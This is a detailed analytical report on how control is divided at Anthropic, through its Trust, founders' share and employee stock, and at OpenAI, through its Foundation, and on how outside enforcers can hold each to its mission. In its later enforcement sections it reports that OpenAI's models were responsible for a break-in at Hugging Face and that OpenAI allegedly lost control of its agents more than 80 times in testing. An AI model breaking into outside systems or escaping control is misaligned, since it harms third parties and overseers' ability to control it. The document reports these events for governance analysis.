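The charter's 75% board requirement would have protected the trustees against a charter amendment, but perhaps not against a change to the trust agreement.

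### Anthropic's five share classes

Anthropic replaced this mix of common and preferred stock before the IPO. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company's leaders would receive extra voting power for the first time, to help protect them from outside stockholders. By late September, Anthropic was asking its stockholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

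Anthropic's amended prospectus of 17 November, *S-1/A-3* (2026), set the new founders' share to take effect immediately before the offering's completion. Anthropic (2026) announced the closing on 20 November.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Economic rights | Conversion or expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Full | Does not convert |
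| N | Strategic partners and the Public Benefit Fund | Only where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the authorized directors | None | No expiry date |
| F | The co-founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None | Lapses after too many founders leave |
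| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None | Not in the prospectus summary |

The "general vote" covers matters put to all stockholders, including the election of the three directors the Trust doesn't choose. Class F's votes rise in proportion to the number of Class A shares, with about 1,004 Class F votes for every 1,000 Class A votes. Class F therefore doesn't lose influence when Anthropic issues more Class A shares, as an ordinary founder's share would.

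Class N stock separates economic rights from votes the most. Zinner reports that Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google held 13.4%, so together they had more than a quarter of the economic rights but no general vote. If Amazon sold its whole stake on the market, the buyers would get votes, but they would share the same 49.9% with every other holder of Class A stock.

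Class E is the hardest to assess. In September, before the filing appeared, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that employees' stock would act as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. The prospectus cover confirms that the class has a restricted vote, but doesn't list the issues on which it can vote.

### How the founders use their one share

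The founders own Class F through a limited liability company that the prospectus calls the Founder LLC. Its first members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Ben Mann is not among them, although Anthropic told Dina that it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (*Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, 2026).

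According to Lichtenberg, a majority of the co-founders decides how to vote the share.

| Founders remaining | Needed to direct the 50.1% | Can a yes-or-no vote tie? |
|---|---|---|
| Seven | Four | Only if someone abstains |
| Six | Four | Yes, 3–3 |
| Five | Three | Only if someone abstains |
| Four | Three | Yes, 2–2 |
| Three | Two | Only if someone abstains |
| Two | Both, until the share lapses | Yes, 1–1 |

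As founders leave, each one who remains has more power. Controlling the share takes four of the seven founders at first, but would take only two after four departures. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are brother and sister, need two allies to direct the vote when there are seven founders and would need one if there were five. If they were two of the last three, they could choose all three directors outside the Trust's control by themselves.

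If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. Suppose the founders divide 3–3 over a proposal and Class A stockholders support it by 60% to 40%. The proposal then passes with 60% of the general vote, and public investors, who normally can't change the result, have decided it. Each side therefore has a reason to compromise before the vote, unless it expects the public to agree with it.

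A deadlock could also happen with all seven founders voting. If they split 3–2–2 among three candidates for a board seat, no candidate would have a majority.

The share lapses after fewer than three of the seven have been in the founders' company for 90 days straight, so five would have to leave. The prospectus calls the seven the company's "initial" members, which suggests that others could join. But according to Lichtenberg, the test counts only the original seven, in which case the founders could not preserve Class F indefinitely by recruiting successors. A founder might still count after leaving a job at Anthropic, because the test is based on membership in the founders' company.

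After a lapse, the Class A stockholders would have the whole general vote and could elect the three directors. How quickly they could replace those directors would depend on whether the seats were staggered, with only some up for election each year. The prospectus cover doesn't describe staggering. If one seat came up each year, stockholders would need two annual meetings to replace two directors and three to replace all of them. With staggered seats, Delaware law would also normally prevent them from removing a director early except for cause, such as misconduct.

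Staggered terms would protect the three directors from a sudden shift in investor opinion, or from a bidder who bought most of the Class A stock. They would make little difference to the Trust, whose four seats would be a majority of the board either way.

### Can founders and employees overrule the Trust?

The founders' 50.1% of the vote does not by itself give them power over the Trust's choices, and overriding those choices would require a separate rule. Class F has no vote on the Trust-elected directors, so the founders could win every general vote and still have only three seats.

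According to Mowshowitz's summary, founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. Neither the summary nor the prospectus cover gives the percentages, but the other published evidence allows a partial check.

The old thresholds cannot have continued unchanged. The first route required the approval of Series A and other preferred stockholders, and Lichtenberg's list of the new classes contains no preferred stock. The second route could have remained in the rules, but it would not produce the result Mowshowitz describes. If an override took 85% of the general vote, the founders' 50.1% would leave them 34.9 percentage points short, so they would also need about 70% of all Class A votes. At a 75% threshold, they would need half. Founders and employees own some Class A stock, but public and earlier investors would almost certainly decide the outcome.

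So if Mowshowitz is right, the rule probably gives Class E a vote of its own, which fits the September report of a tie-breaker. Employees would then decide any disagreement between the founders and the Trust, and a vote for the founders would overrule the Trust. The same rule might let employees and the Trust overrule the founders on some questions, but no published description includes this.

An override that works without the Trust's agreement must be in the trust agreement, or in a charter clause that takes effect when the right classes of stock vote for it. An ordinary charter amendment wouldn't work either, because Anthropic's board would have to approve it first, and a full set of Trust-elected directors could refuse.

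Suppose the four Trust-elected directors vote to dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive because he wants to release a model they consider dangerous. The trustees support them. On Mowshowitz's reading, the dispute could continue like this:

1. **The founders look for four votes among themselves.** Dario and Daniela Amodei are two of the seven. Unless the founders' agreement excludes members with a personal interest, the chief executive could vote on an attempt to save his own job.

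2. **The employees vote their Class E stock.** If enough of them side with the founders, the Trust loses. If they don't, the dismissal stands.

3. **The founders use the override.** Depending on its terms, they might reverse one decision, change the Trust's powers or end the Trust altogether. loops presumed that the trust agreement in force before the IPO let a large majority of stockholders dissolve it.

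The employees would have the deciding vote in this example, and their choice is hard to predict. Many people join Anthropic because of its stated mission, and its safety researchers might understand the danger better than the trustees. But employees also own shares whose value a long delay could reduce, and they work for the executives asking for their support. Anthropic's employees could reverse a chief executive's dismissal by a formal vote, whereas OpenAI's staff in 2023 had to threaten to leave.

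The percentage of Class E votes required for an override would make a large difference. With a bare majority, management could win by persuading just over half the staff in a moment of crisis. A requirement of 75% or 85% would give a worried minority, perhaps including most of the safety researchers, a real chance to block the override. It would also matter whether employees had equal votes or senior staff had more.

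### Who gained and who lost at the IPO

Outside investors lost the most influence. Under the old thresholds, the preferred stockholders could block the first route, and the second required nearly everyone's support. If the trust agreement used those terms, neither the founders nor the employees could have changed the Trust without substantial support from investors. On Mowshowitz's reading, they can now change it without that support.

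People who bought shares at the IPO never had the old power to override the Trust. In June, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) presented that override as a way for investors to defeat the mission. The warning was reasonable for the structure Anthropic had then. Public investors now have at most 49.9% of a general vote that doesn't apply to the Trust's directors, and Class N holders such as Amazon have no share of that vote.

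The founders gained both by securing the general vote and by replacing investors with their own employees as the partners they need for an override. The original safeguard mainly protected investors from trustees who ignored their interests. The new one can also protect executives from the body meant to supervise them, which is harder to justify as a failsafe. The best argument for it is that the founders know the company's work and have pledged away most of their shares, so they may be less tempted than investors to overrule the trustees for money.

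Employees now have their own vote, and the founders may be unable to overrule the Trust without employees' support. Before the IPO, employees who held ordinary voting stock counted only as part of the second route, where investors' holdings were likely to outweigh theirs.

The change makes the trustees less vulnerable to a coalition of investors, and a bidder could buy every Class A share without gaining control of the Trust's seats. But it also makes them more vulnerable to management, because seven founders and their staff can organize a vote more easily than a large group of investors with different interests. That danger may diminish as founders leave. Until then, the trustees are weakest against management, the group they are most likely to need to restrain.

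## How the rules can be amended with consent

The Foundation and the Trust can also give up power voluntarily. Management may find it easier to ask for their agreement than to organize an override, particularly when the people it asks already trust management.

### What needs the Foundation's approval

The memorandum signed by the California Attorney General lists six actions for which OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's prior written approval. Most of the wording comes from the company's charter. For some of the actions, the Foundation must also notify the attorney general 21 days before it consents.

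| Action that needs approval | What the Foundation can block | Is 21 days' notice due? |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the Corporate Governance Guidelines | The board loosening its own policies | Not listed |
| Amending Article III of the charter | A change to the company's mission | Yes |
| Agreeing to or completing a "Deemed Liquidation Event" or a sale of material assets | A sale of the company or of the assets that make it valuable | If control of the company changes |
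| Issuing more Class N stock | Someone else sharing the power to appoint directors | Not listed |
| Creating or issuing other stock that votes on directors, apart from the exceptions for Class B | Investors gaining a vote for directors through new shares or new rights for old ones | If a charter amendment ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint or materially reduces its Class N rights |
| Changing the charter or bylaws in a way that "disproportionately and adversely" affects the holder of Class N | A direct attack on the Foundation's special rights | As above, for the charter only |

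In venture capital contracts, a "Deemed Liquidation Event" usually means a merger or sale that the charter treats as if the company had closed down, so that investors get paid. Because of this approval right, OpenAI Group cannot sell its models and data centers and leave the Foundation in control of an empty company. It is less clear whether an exclusive license to the models would count as a sale.

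The last right also covers changes made "by way of merger or otherwise". Delaware law gives a class of stock its own vote on a charter amendment that harms its special rights, but courts have generally not extended that vote to the same change made through a merger. Without the merger wording, OpenAI Group could set up a shell company, merge with it and adopt a new charter that left out the Foundation's stock.

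The phrase "disproportionately and adversely" covers only changes that hurt the Foundation as a holder of Class N, and hurt it more than they hurt others. This leaves some doubt about whether approval is needed to repeal the rule that OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions. The memorandum requires the charter to contain that rule but does not place it in Article III, where every amendment needs approval. If the rule is elsewhere, OpenAI Group could argue that repealing it needs no approval because the Foundation would keep its right to choose directors. The repeal would still conflict with the memorandum, and the Foundation could replace the directors who proposed it.

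The Foundation's board can end all six rights at once by giving up the Class N stock. Doing so is not listed among the actions that require notice, but it would probably count as a change of control, which is listed.

### How easily the Foundation could agree

The memorandum contains no rule for how the Foundation's board votes on consent. Under Delaware's default rule, a majority of directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides. On a board of eleven, consent would take six votes if everyone attends and four if only six directors do. The Foundation's bylaws may require more.

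Because the boards overlap, most of the people asked to approve a proposal may already have voted for it as directors of OpenAI Group.

The directors' duty to the mission is the main restraint inside the Foundation, but it did not prevent the December 2024 proposal to end the nonprofit's control.

The 21 days give California's attorney general time to respond before the Foundation consents, though the memorandum does not let him veto these changes. The period does not begin until OpenAI files a notice that includes all material facts. The attorney general may hire experts to review the proposal, and the Foundation must pay their reasonable costs.

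OpenAI could also try to renegotiate the memorandum itself, which can end only if both sides agree in writing. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement because its structure was making it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation.

No change to the Class N rights has become public since the recapitalization. An IPO could prompt the first request for consent. If the shares sold to the public carried a vote on directors, the Foundation would have to approve them unless one of the Class B exceptions applied.

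### The two routes through Anthropic's trustees

In 2023, Anthropic used one set of amendment procedures for its charter, the trust agreement and the main contracts between the company and the Trust. According to Morley and colleagues, these procedures governed changes that could materially alter the Trust or its rights. Apart from the stockholders' override, there were two ways to make such a change:

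- The trustees and the stockholders could agree to it.
- The trustees and Anthropic's directors could agree to it, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.

The second route let Anthropic adjust an untested design without a stockholder vote. It made sense for this route to expire once trustees could choose most of the directors, because they could then have appointed people willing to approve whatever the trustees wanted, including more power for the Trust. From then on, stockholders had to agree to changes.

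Amending the rules through the directors stopped being possible in November 2024, when the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. The cutoff applied whether or not the Trust had used that right.

Trustees appoint one another by majority vote. If they approve amendments the same way, three of the four current trustees would have to agree. None of them is a director of Anthropic, so none would already have voted for management's proposal on the board. That should make their consent harder to get than the Foundation's. But trustees could properly give up some power for a business reason, whereas the Foundation's directors would have to justify the same concession by its benefit to the mission.

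### Class T stock and the rules after the IPO

Anthropic's IPO filing included new charter documents and the trust agreement. Readers should look there for the current amendment thresholds, because the rules described in 2023 and 2024 may no longer apply.

A new rule adds an approval step for one of the Trust's four board seats, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. When the trustees nominate this "designated" director, or remove the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision. If it refuses, Anthropic's employees vote on the decision.

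This may be what Mowshowitz had in mind when he concluded that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. If so, their power covers only one seat. They could not use it to abolish the Trust or to reverse other board decisions, such as the dismissal of a chief executive. But it would still leave the trustees with firm control of only three of the seven seats.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that employees lose their Class E voting stock if they join a competitor. This rule gives employees who vote another reason to care about the company's success and keeps rivals' staff out of Anthropic's decisions, but a safety researcher who leaves for another AI developer in protest also loses the vote.

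The trustees could also end their own power by converting Class T stock into ordinary stock, which would have left the Trust with one vote among billions. Before the IPO, loops found, the conversion also required supermajorities of several classes of stock. This requirement prevented trustees and management from ending the arrangement in a private deal, although the conversion would have given stockholders more power.

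Anthropic's filing also provides for a future in which Class T stock no longer exists or belongs to someone else, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". As KSL describes the rules, directors would have to follow the charter's provisions on the public benefit purpose even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the stock. Directors would therefore still have to balance profit with the public benefit after the Trust had lost control of the board, but the person choosing most of them might care only about profit.

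The filing also provides for a staggered board after the founders' special share lapses. Directors will then divide into three groups of similar size and serve three-year terms.

### What Anthropic has changed so far

According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company created the Class T stock at its Series C funding round and has amended its charter several times since. Each amendment needed the board's approval and normally a stockholder vote. It is less clear whether the trustees also agreed.

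| Date | Change to the charter | Did the trustees agree? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Created Class T stock and the Trust's right to elect directors | The Trust did not yet hold the stock |
| February 2026 | Set the board at seven seats and gave the Trust four | Not known |
| By October 2026 | Dropped the rule that the investors' director or 61% of directors had to approve certain matters | Not known, but the change helped the Trust |
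| 17 September 2026 | Combined 1,000 Class T shares into one | Probably, if the amendment also cut the number of authorized shares |
| November 2026 | Created the founders' and employees' classes for the IPO | Probably for at least part of it |

Delaware law normally gives a class of stock its own vote when an amendment changes the number of authorized shares in that class, unless the charter waives the vote. The Trust may therefore have had to approve even the technical change of September 2026.

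The IPO amendment was much more important, but neither Anthropic nor the trustees appear to have announced whether the trustees approved the founders' share.

Under the 2023 procedures, the founders' 50.1% share required the trustees' consent only if it materially altered the Trust or its rights. Anthropic could reasonably argue that it did not, since the share applies to three board seats that the Trust never controlled.

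The trustees may nevertheless have voted on the charter that created the founders' share. Class T once had a very small financial claim, but it has none in the prospectus. Removing such a claim normally requires the class's consent, and companies usually put a new charter to a single vote. If Anthropic removed the claim in the IPO charter, the trustees would have had to accept or reject the founders' share together with the rest of the charter.

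The directors elected by the Trust probably had a say too. In early October the three of them could have tied a board vote on the plan. Dario Amodei probably could not have broken that tie, because he had a conflict of interest as a future owner of the founders' share. So at least one of the three probably supported the plan or chose not to vote against it.

Anthropic's filing justified the founders' share by describing the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. This is an argument for trusting the founders, but it does not explain why the mission needed them to control the general vote when the Trust could already elect most of the board. One possible reason is that public investors would otherwise have chosen the other three directors and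 could have won any dispute that reached a general vote.

### One proposal: removing the public benefit purpose

To delete the public benefit purpose from its charter, either company would also have to become an ordinary corporation, because a PBC must name a specific public benefit. Delaware used to require a two-thirds stockholder vote for this. Since 2020, a majority of the outstanding voting stock has been enough unless the charter sets a higher threshold.

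#### At OpenAI Group

OpenAI Group's board would have to adopt any proposal to change the company's purpose, and the Foundation would have to approve it in writing because the purpose is in Article III. The Foundation would give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before approving it. OpenAI would also need his agreement to change the memorandum, which requires the company's mission to be identical to the Foundation's.

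Stockholders would vote as well. If every share had one vote and the Foundation voted its 26% stake in favor, holders of about a third of the remaining shares would have to support the proposal.

The attorney general is probably the biggest obstacle, because nine people could vote for the proposal on both boards.

The Foundation might avoid part of the problem by rewriting its own mission in vaguer terms and having OpenAI Group copy the new wording, which would keep the two missions identical. The memorandum keeps the Foundation's mission unchanged "as of the Recapitalization", a phrase that does not clearly rule out later changes. The attorney general would still receive notice of the change to OpenAI Group's mission and would still supervise how the Foundation used its charitable assets.

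#### At Anthropic

Anthropic has already changed its purpose once. Willison (2026) found that its 2021 charter committed the company to developing AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. The new wording is broader in some ways but keeps the commitment to responsible development.

Deleting Anthropic's purpose might not require the trustees' direct consent. The 2023 procedures protected the Trust and its rights, and the Trust could still elect directors if the purpose were deleted. The Foundation has a clearer right because it must approve any change to Article III. Anthropic's new charter may protect the purpose separately. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes Class E stock as voting on "specified protections", which might include protection of the purpose.

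Otherwise, the Trust would have to rely on its directors. On a full board, its four directors could reject the proposal 4–3, but if the designated director supported management, it would pass by the same margin. The trustees could try to remove that director before the stockholder vote, but the nominating committee could refuse, and the employees would then decide.

The founders would decide the stockholder vote with their 50.1%. If they deadlocked, the Class A vote would decide, and Amodei might have some influence there too. Rijo reports that Amodei holds irrevocable proxies to vote the shares of two charities.

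Ya Libnan's account includes the founders' successors, so the power to block the change could last much longer than Lichtenberg's account of the founders' share suggests.

Removing the purpose at Anthropic requires agreement between two groups that are separate at least on paper. The founders can block it, and so can four Trust-elected directors acting together, so Anthropic's arrangement looks stronger than OpenAI's if management has won over one set of overseers. At OpenAI, the people who would have to agree are less separate, but the company must involve a public official who does not depend on it. Its arrangement therefore looks stronger if everyone inside the company wants the change.

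### What the public can read

For most of the Trust's existence, outsiders could not check its amendment rules. Anyone could buy Anthropic's charter from Delaware, as a blogger did in 2024 for *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, but the trust agreement was private. Bilanz reported on 22 October 2026 that Anthropic had still not disclosed the rules that govern the Trust.

Four days later, Anthropic filed its prospectus with 33 exhibits. Rijo's inventory includes five charter and bylaw documents as well as the trust and founder agreements. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts, including prices and the revenue targets that affect Google's funding.

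| | Public | Not known to be public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Charter and bylaws; trust agreement; founder agreement; investors' rights agreement; a stockholders' agreement | The Voting Agreement that loops identified; redacted parts of commercial contracts |
| OpenAI | California memorandum; OpenAI Group's charter; the statement of principles called the OpenAI Charter | The contract that gives the safety committee its approval right; the 2024 resolution that defines the committee's authority; the agreement on the Foundation's use of staff and models |

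The Voting Agreement may no longer matter, because private companies' voting agreements usually end at an IPO. It could still help explain how the Trust chose its directors before then.

OpenAI's missing documents are more important because they govern powers that the Foundation has now. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to publish the safety committee's contract, which goes only to California's attorney general. The company's confidential IPO filing probably contains some of the missing documents. If OpenAI goes ahead with the offering, it must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts formally marketing the shares to investors.

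## Who can enforce the mission from outside

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises the OpenAI Foundation because it is a charity, but Anthropic's Trust has no such supervisor. This difference would matter most if the people responsible for protecting the mission neglected it, because someone outside would then have to step in. For example, the Foundation's directors might approve whatever management wanted, or Anthropic's trustees might keep electing directors who never challenged management.

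### How states supervise the Foundation

Suing a charity's directors for neglecting their duties is mainly the state attorney general's job. In California, the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act makes the attorney general primarily responsible for protecting charitable assets and ensuring that charities follow their governing documents. The Foundation is a Delaware corporation, but the act also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. Delaware's attorney general also has authority, as the legal representative of the Foundation's beneficiaries.

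Both attorneys general can examine how the Foundation uses its control of OpenAI Group. Not For Private Gain argues that they could in principle intervene if the Foundation kept directors who undermined the mission, or if its safety committee allowed a dangerous model to be released for commercial reasons. In charity cases, attorneys general can generally ask a court to enforce directors' duties, remove directors or recover misused assets.

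The attorneys general of California and Delaware can't overrule a decision by OpenAI's directors just because they disagree with it. Courts usually defer to directors who informed themselves and acted in good faith. If OpenAI's safety committee studied a model, approved its release and turned out to be wrong, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, would have to show something worse than a mistake, such as members ignoring clear warnings or trying to protect the share price. He would need minutes, emails and testimony to prove it.

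The mission's wording may make outside enforcement harder. Alnoor Ebrahim, the scholar who noted that OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, told Fortune (2026) that "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it" because neither corporation's mission explicitly mentions safety. He may be too pessimistic, since the Delaware Department of Justice described the mission in 2025 as including "the safe development and distribution" of artificial general intelligence, and OpenAI Group's charter has a separate rule on safety decisions.

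### What the California memorandum adds

The memorandum that the California Attorney General signed turns an occasional power to investigate into regular contact.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Public reports | OpenAI Group will report at least annually on its progress toward the mission | No required contents, audit or exact due date |
| Meetings | Members of a Foundation committee will be available twice a year, and senior OpenAI Group staff every quarter or more often | The attorney general's office has to use them |
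| Information | OpenAI will provide timely information before those meetings | No general right to demand particular documents |
| Notice | The Foundation will give 21 days' notice before consenting to certain major changes, including a move of either headquarters out of California | No veto |
| Training | Directors on both boards will study their duties to each corporation every year | OpenAI Group's own compliance chief and outside counsel teach it |
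| Duration | The agreement lasts until both sides end it in writing | A future attorney general could agree to end it |
| Disputes | The Superior Court in San Francisco will decide them | No fixed penalties |

If OpenAI refused to hold the meetings, Bonta would presumably ask the San Francisco court to order it to hold them. The memorandum defines the parties as the attorney general and the Foundation, so the court would probably issue the order against the Foundation, which would then have to make OpenAI Group comply.

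Bonta also reserved all his other rights, and his promise not to object to the recapitalization depended on OpenAI giving him accurate information. If he found that the company had misled him about something important, he could argue that the promise no longer held. But a court would hesitate to undo the recapitalization of such a large company after investors had put in billions more.

Delaware's published list of commitments is shorter. It includes advance notice of significant governance changes but no public reports or regular meetings.

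Not For Private Gain argues that attorneys general now have a narrower role than before the recapitalization, because the nonprofit they supervise controls less of the business. It adds that they may supervise more in practice, because they have specific promises to check and meetings where they can ask about them.

### The first mission report

Not For Private Gain (2026) expected OpenAI Group's first report around late October 2026, a year after the recapitalization. It proposed eight topics for the report, including what OpenAI counts as a safety and security decision, when the safety committee has used its authority, how staff told the committee about incidents, and whether an IPO would affect the Foundation's powers. It also asked for specific figures on the committee's staff and funding, so the public could track them from year to year.

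OpenAI Group does not appear to have published the report by early December. It may have released the material under another title, or it may interpret "at least annually" to mean by the end of the calendar year. If the report is late, the attorney general can raise it at the next quarterly meeting and, if necessary, in court.

Anthropic has published a comparable document, its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), and says it will do so every year. This goes beyond Delaware law, which requires a PBC to report on its public benefit only every two years, and only to stockholders. The report assesses the company against five goals, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits with everyone, and ends with commentary from the Trust. But Anthropic chose the goals itself, and no official is known to have the right to insist on better ones.

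### From investigation to lawsuit

In July 2026, Bracy and Aguilar wrote that California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office had confirmed, in reply to their public records request, that it was investigating OpenAI. The subject of the investigation isn't public. It probably didn't begin over the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software, because their article appeared only one day after OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

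The Hugging Face incident brought in other states. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts elsewhere told OpenAI in a letter on 4 August that the company had failed to confirm that its test environment was isolated. Alabama issued a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). In August Bonta announced a formal investigation of the incident, and in late September he served a subpoena (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

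In mid-November the California Attorney General sued both the Foundation and OpenAI Group. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and answered subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages.

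The laws cited on the complaint's first page concern unfair competition and public nuisance, and they also apply to ordinary businesses. Bonta could bring similar claims against Anthropic if its agents did similar damage. An attorney general doesn't need a special role in supervising charities to name the Foundation in a lawsuit, since the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) had already named it in June. Bonta has shown that he will take OpenAI to court over safety, but a claim that the Foundation's directors had neglected their mission would be a separate case and need different evidence.

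Such a case might concern what the safety committee knew. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The public doesn't know whether anyone told the committee. If its members knew and did nothing, Bonta could question their judgment or motives. If nobody told them, he could ask why the Foundation had no reliable way of finding out. The current lawsuit might produce documents that answer both questions.

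California can also penalize OpenAI under SB 53, the state's law on advanced AI, if the company breaks its own Frontier Governance Framework. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October about their safety incidents and safeguards. California and the FTC enforce safety and consumer protection laws, which cover only part of what either company promises in its mission.

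### Who can take Anthropic's trustees to court

In 2023, only Anthropic and certain groups of long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust agreement. Morley and colleagues did not say how much stock those groups needed or how long they had to hold it. Whether the rule survived the IPO depends on the trust agreement Anthropic filed with its prospectus in October 2026. The rule matters to public investors because they could not yet meet any lengthy holding requirement.

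No public official appears to have standing to enforce the agreement unless its terms grant it. Attorneys general supervise charitable trusts, but the Trust's purpose includes balancing the mission with stockholders' financial interests, which makes it hard to classify as a charity. Delaware's statute on noncharitable purpose trusts generally leaves enforcement to a person named in the trust's terms or appointed by a court. Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund may be a charity that an attorney general can supervise, but the fund has no control over the trustees.

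The two enforcers from 2023 are poorly suited to policing passive trustees. If the trustees stopped filling vacancies and reelected directors who always agreed with management, executives would have little reason to complain. A lawsuit by the company would normally need the board's support, and on a full board at least one of the four Trust-elected directors would have to vote to sue the people who elected them. Large stockholders might welcome trustees who left the business alone.

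Trustees are more likely to be taken to court for interfering too much than for doing too little, even though the trust agreement applies equally to both failures. If they replaced directors to stop a profitable product, management and investors would both have reason to claim that the trustees had ignored stockholders' interests.

### Stockholder suits under Delaware's PBC law

Stockholders can also sue a PBC's directors for breaching their balancing duty, but Delaware requires the plaintiffs to together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, the minimum is 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

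Anthropic's listing therefore made these suits much easier to bring. At the $1.5 trillion valuation Reuters expected, 2% of the company would be worth $30 billion, whereas an advocacy group with wealthy supporters could buy $2 million of shares. OpenAI Group is still private, so the 2% rule applies. Not For Private Gain valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September. If that stake was still 26% of the company, 2% would be worth about $15 billion.

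The Foundation easily meets the 2% requirement, but it would be suing directors it can replace. The Trust probably can't sue under this rule, because its single share presumably has almost no market value.

Plaintiffs who meet the threshold still have a difficult case. Under Delaware law, directors meet the balancing duty if their decision was informed, free of conflicts of interest and one that a person of sound judgment could approve. The board in the earlier example, which considered all three interests and then launched a model, would probably win. A person harmed by the model could not use the balancing duty to sue, because under the statute directors owe no duty to outsiders based on the outsiders' interest in the public benefit.

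Most stockholders also have a financial reason not to sue over the mission. If an investor with $2 million of Anthropic stock sued to delay a dangerous model and won, and the share price fell by 3%, she would lose $60,000 on top of her legal costs, while the benefit would go mainly to people who own no stock. She would get a better return from a suit demanding that the company give more weight to profit. Lawyers who work for a share of the money they recover would have little reason to take the mission case.

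*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google, an ordinary for-profit company, and concludes that all three resolve conflicts in favor of financial interest. If that is right, the stockholders best able to pay for a lawsuit will usually approve of the decisions they could challenge. Anthropic's lower threshold still helps the few who disagree. A mission-minded investor might, even after losing in court, force the company to explain a decision it would have preferred to keep private.

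### What a public enforcer costs

An attorney general doesn't need a financial stake or the consent of either board, and so can act even when no one inside OpenAI wants to enforce the mission. But California and Delaware both elect their attorneys general, and future ones may have other priorities.

California also benefits from OpenAI's growth. The memorandum opens with several paragraphs about jobs and tax revenue, and *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists the company's commitment to stay in the state among the concessions the California Attorney General won. An attorney general might be lenient with OpenAI for fear of losing a large employer, or might use the same powers to harass the company out of dislike for its politics. So far, both Democratic and Republican attorneys general have pursued the Hugging Face incident, which suggests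 that party politics doesn't fully explain their interest.

Money is another constraint. The Foundation's duty to pay for outside experts doesn't cover an investigation into whether the safety committee is doing its work, so the state would have to pay for its own experts to examine highly complex software. If Bonta's account of the subpoenas is accurate, OpenAI can also slow such an investigation.

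Anthropic's trustees are better protected from political pressure than the OpenAI Foundation's directors, because no attorney general can demand regular meetings with the trustees or threaten to have them removed for neglecting a charity. This independence would be valuable if a government wanted Anthropic to act against its mission, but it also protects trustees who do nothing to enforce it.

Anthropic could reduce that risk without giving a politician control. It could amend the trust agreement to name an independent enforcer, such as a retired judge, with access to the Trust's records and a fixed budget for going to court. To be useful against passive trustees, the enforcer would need a term that neither they nor management could cut short.

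## How each design has fared under commercial pressure

OpenAI's nonprofit board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, but within days he was reinstated and most of the directors had agreed to leave. OpenAI has since replaced the structure that board worked under. The later record at both companies is harder to interpret because executives made most of the visible decisions, and the Foundation and the Trust do much of their work in private.

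### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board removed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It had the legal right to do so because the nonprofit controlled the business completely, no investor had a vote, and four of the six directors supported the decision. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's president and chaired the board.

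Microsoft and OpenAI's employees had no formal say in the board's decision to dismiss Altman, but they got it reversed. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. OpenAI had two interim chief executives in three days. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, as Stokel-Walker recounts, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

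The employees' threat to leave worked because a nonprofit can hold every vote in a company and still be unable to make its engineers stay. If the directors had held out, they would have controlled a company without its staff, and the employees would probably have gone on building the same technology at Microsoft, with no nonprofit above them.

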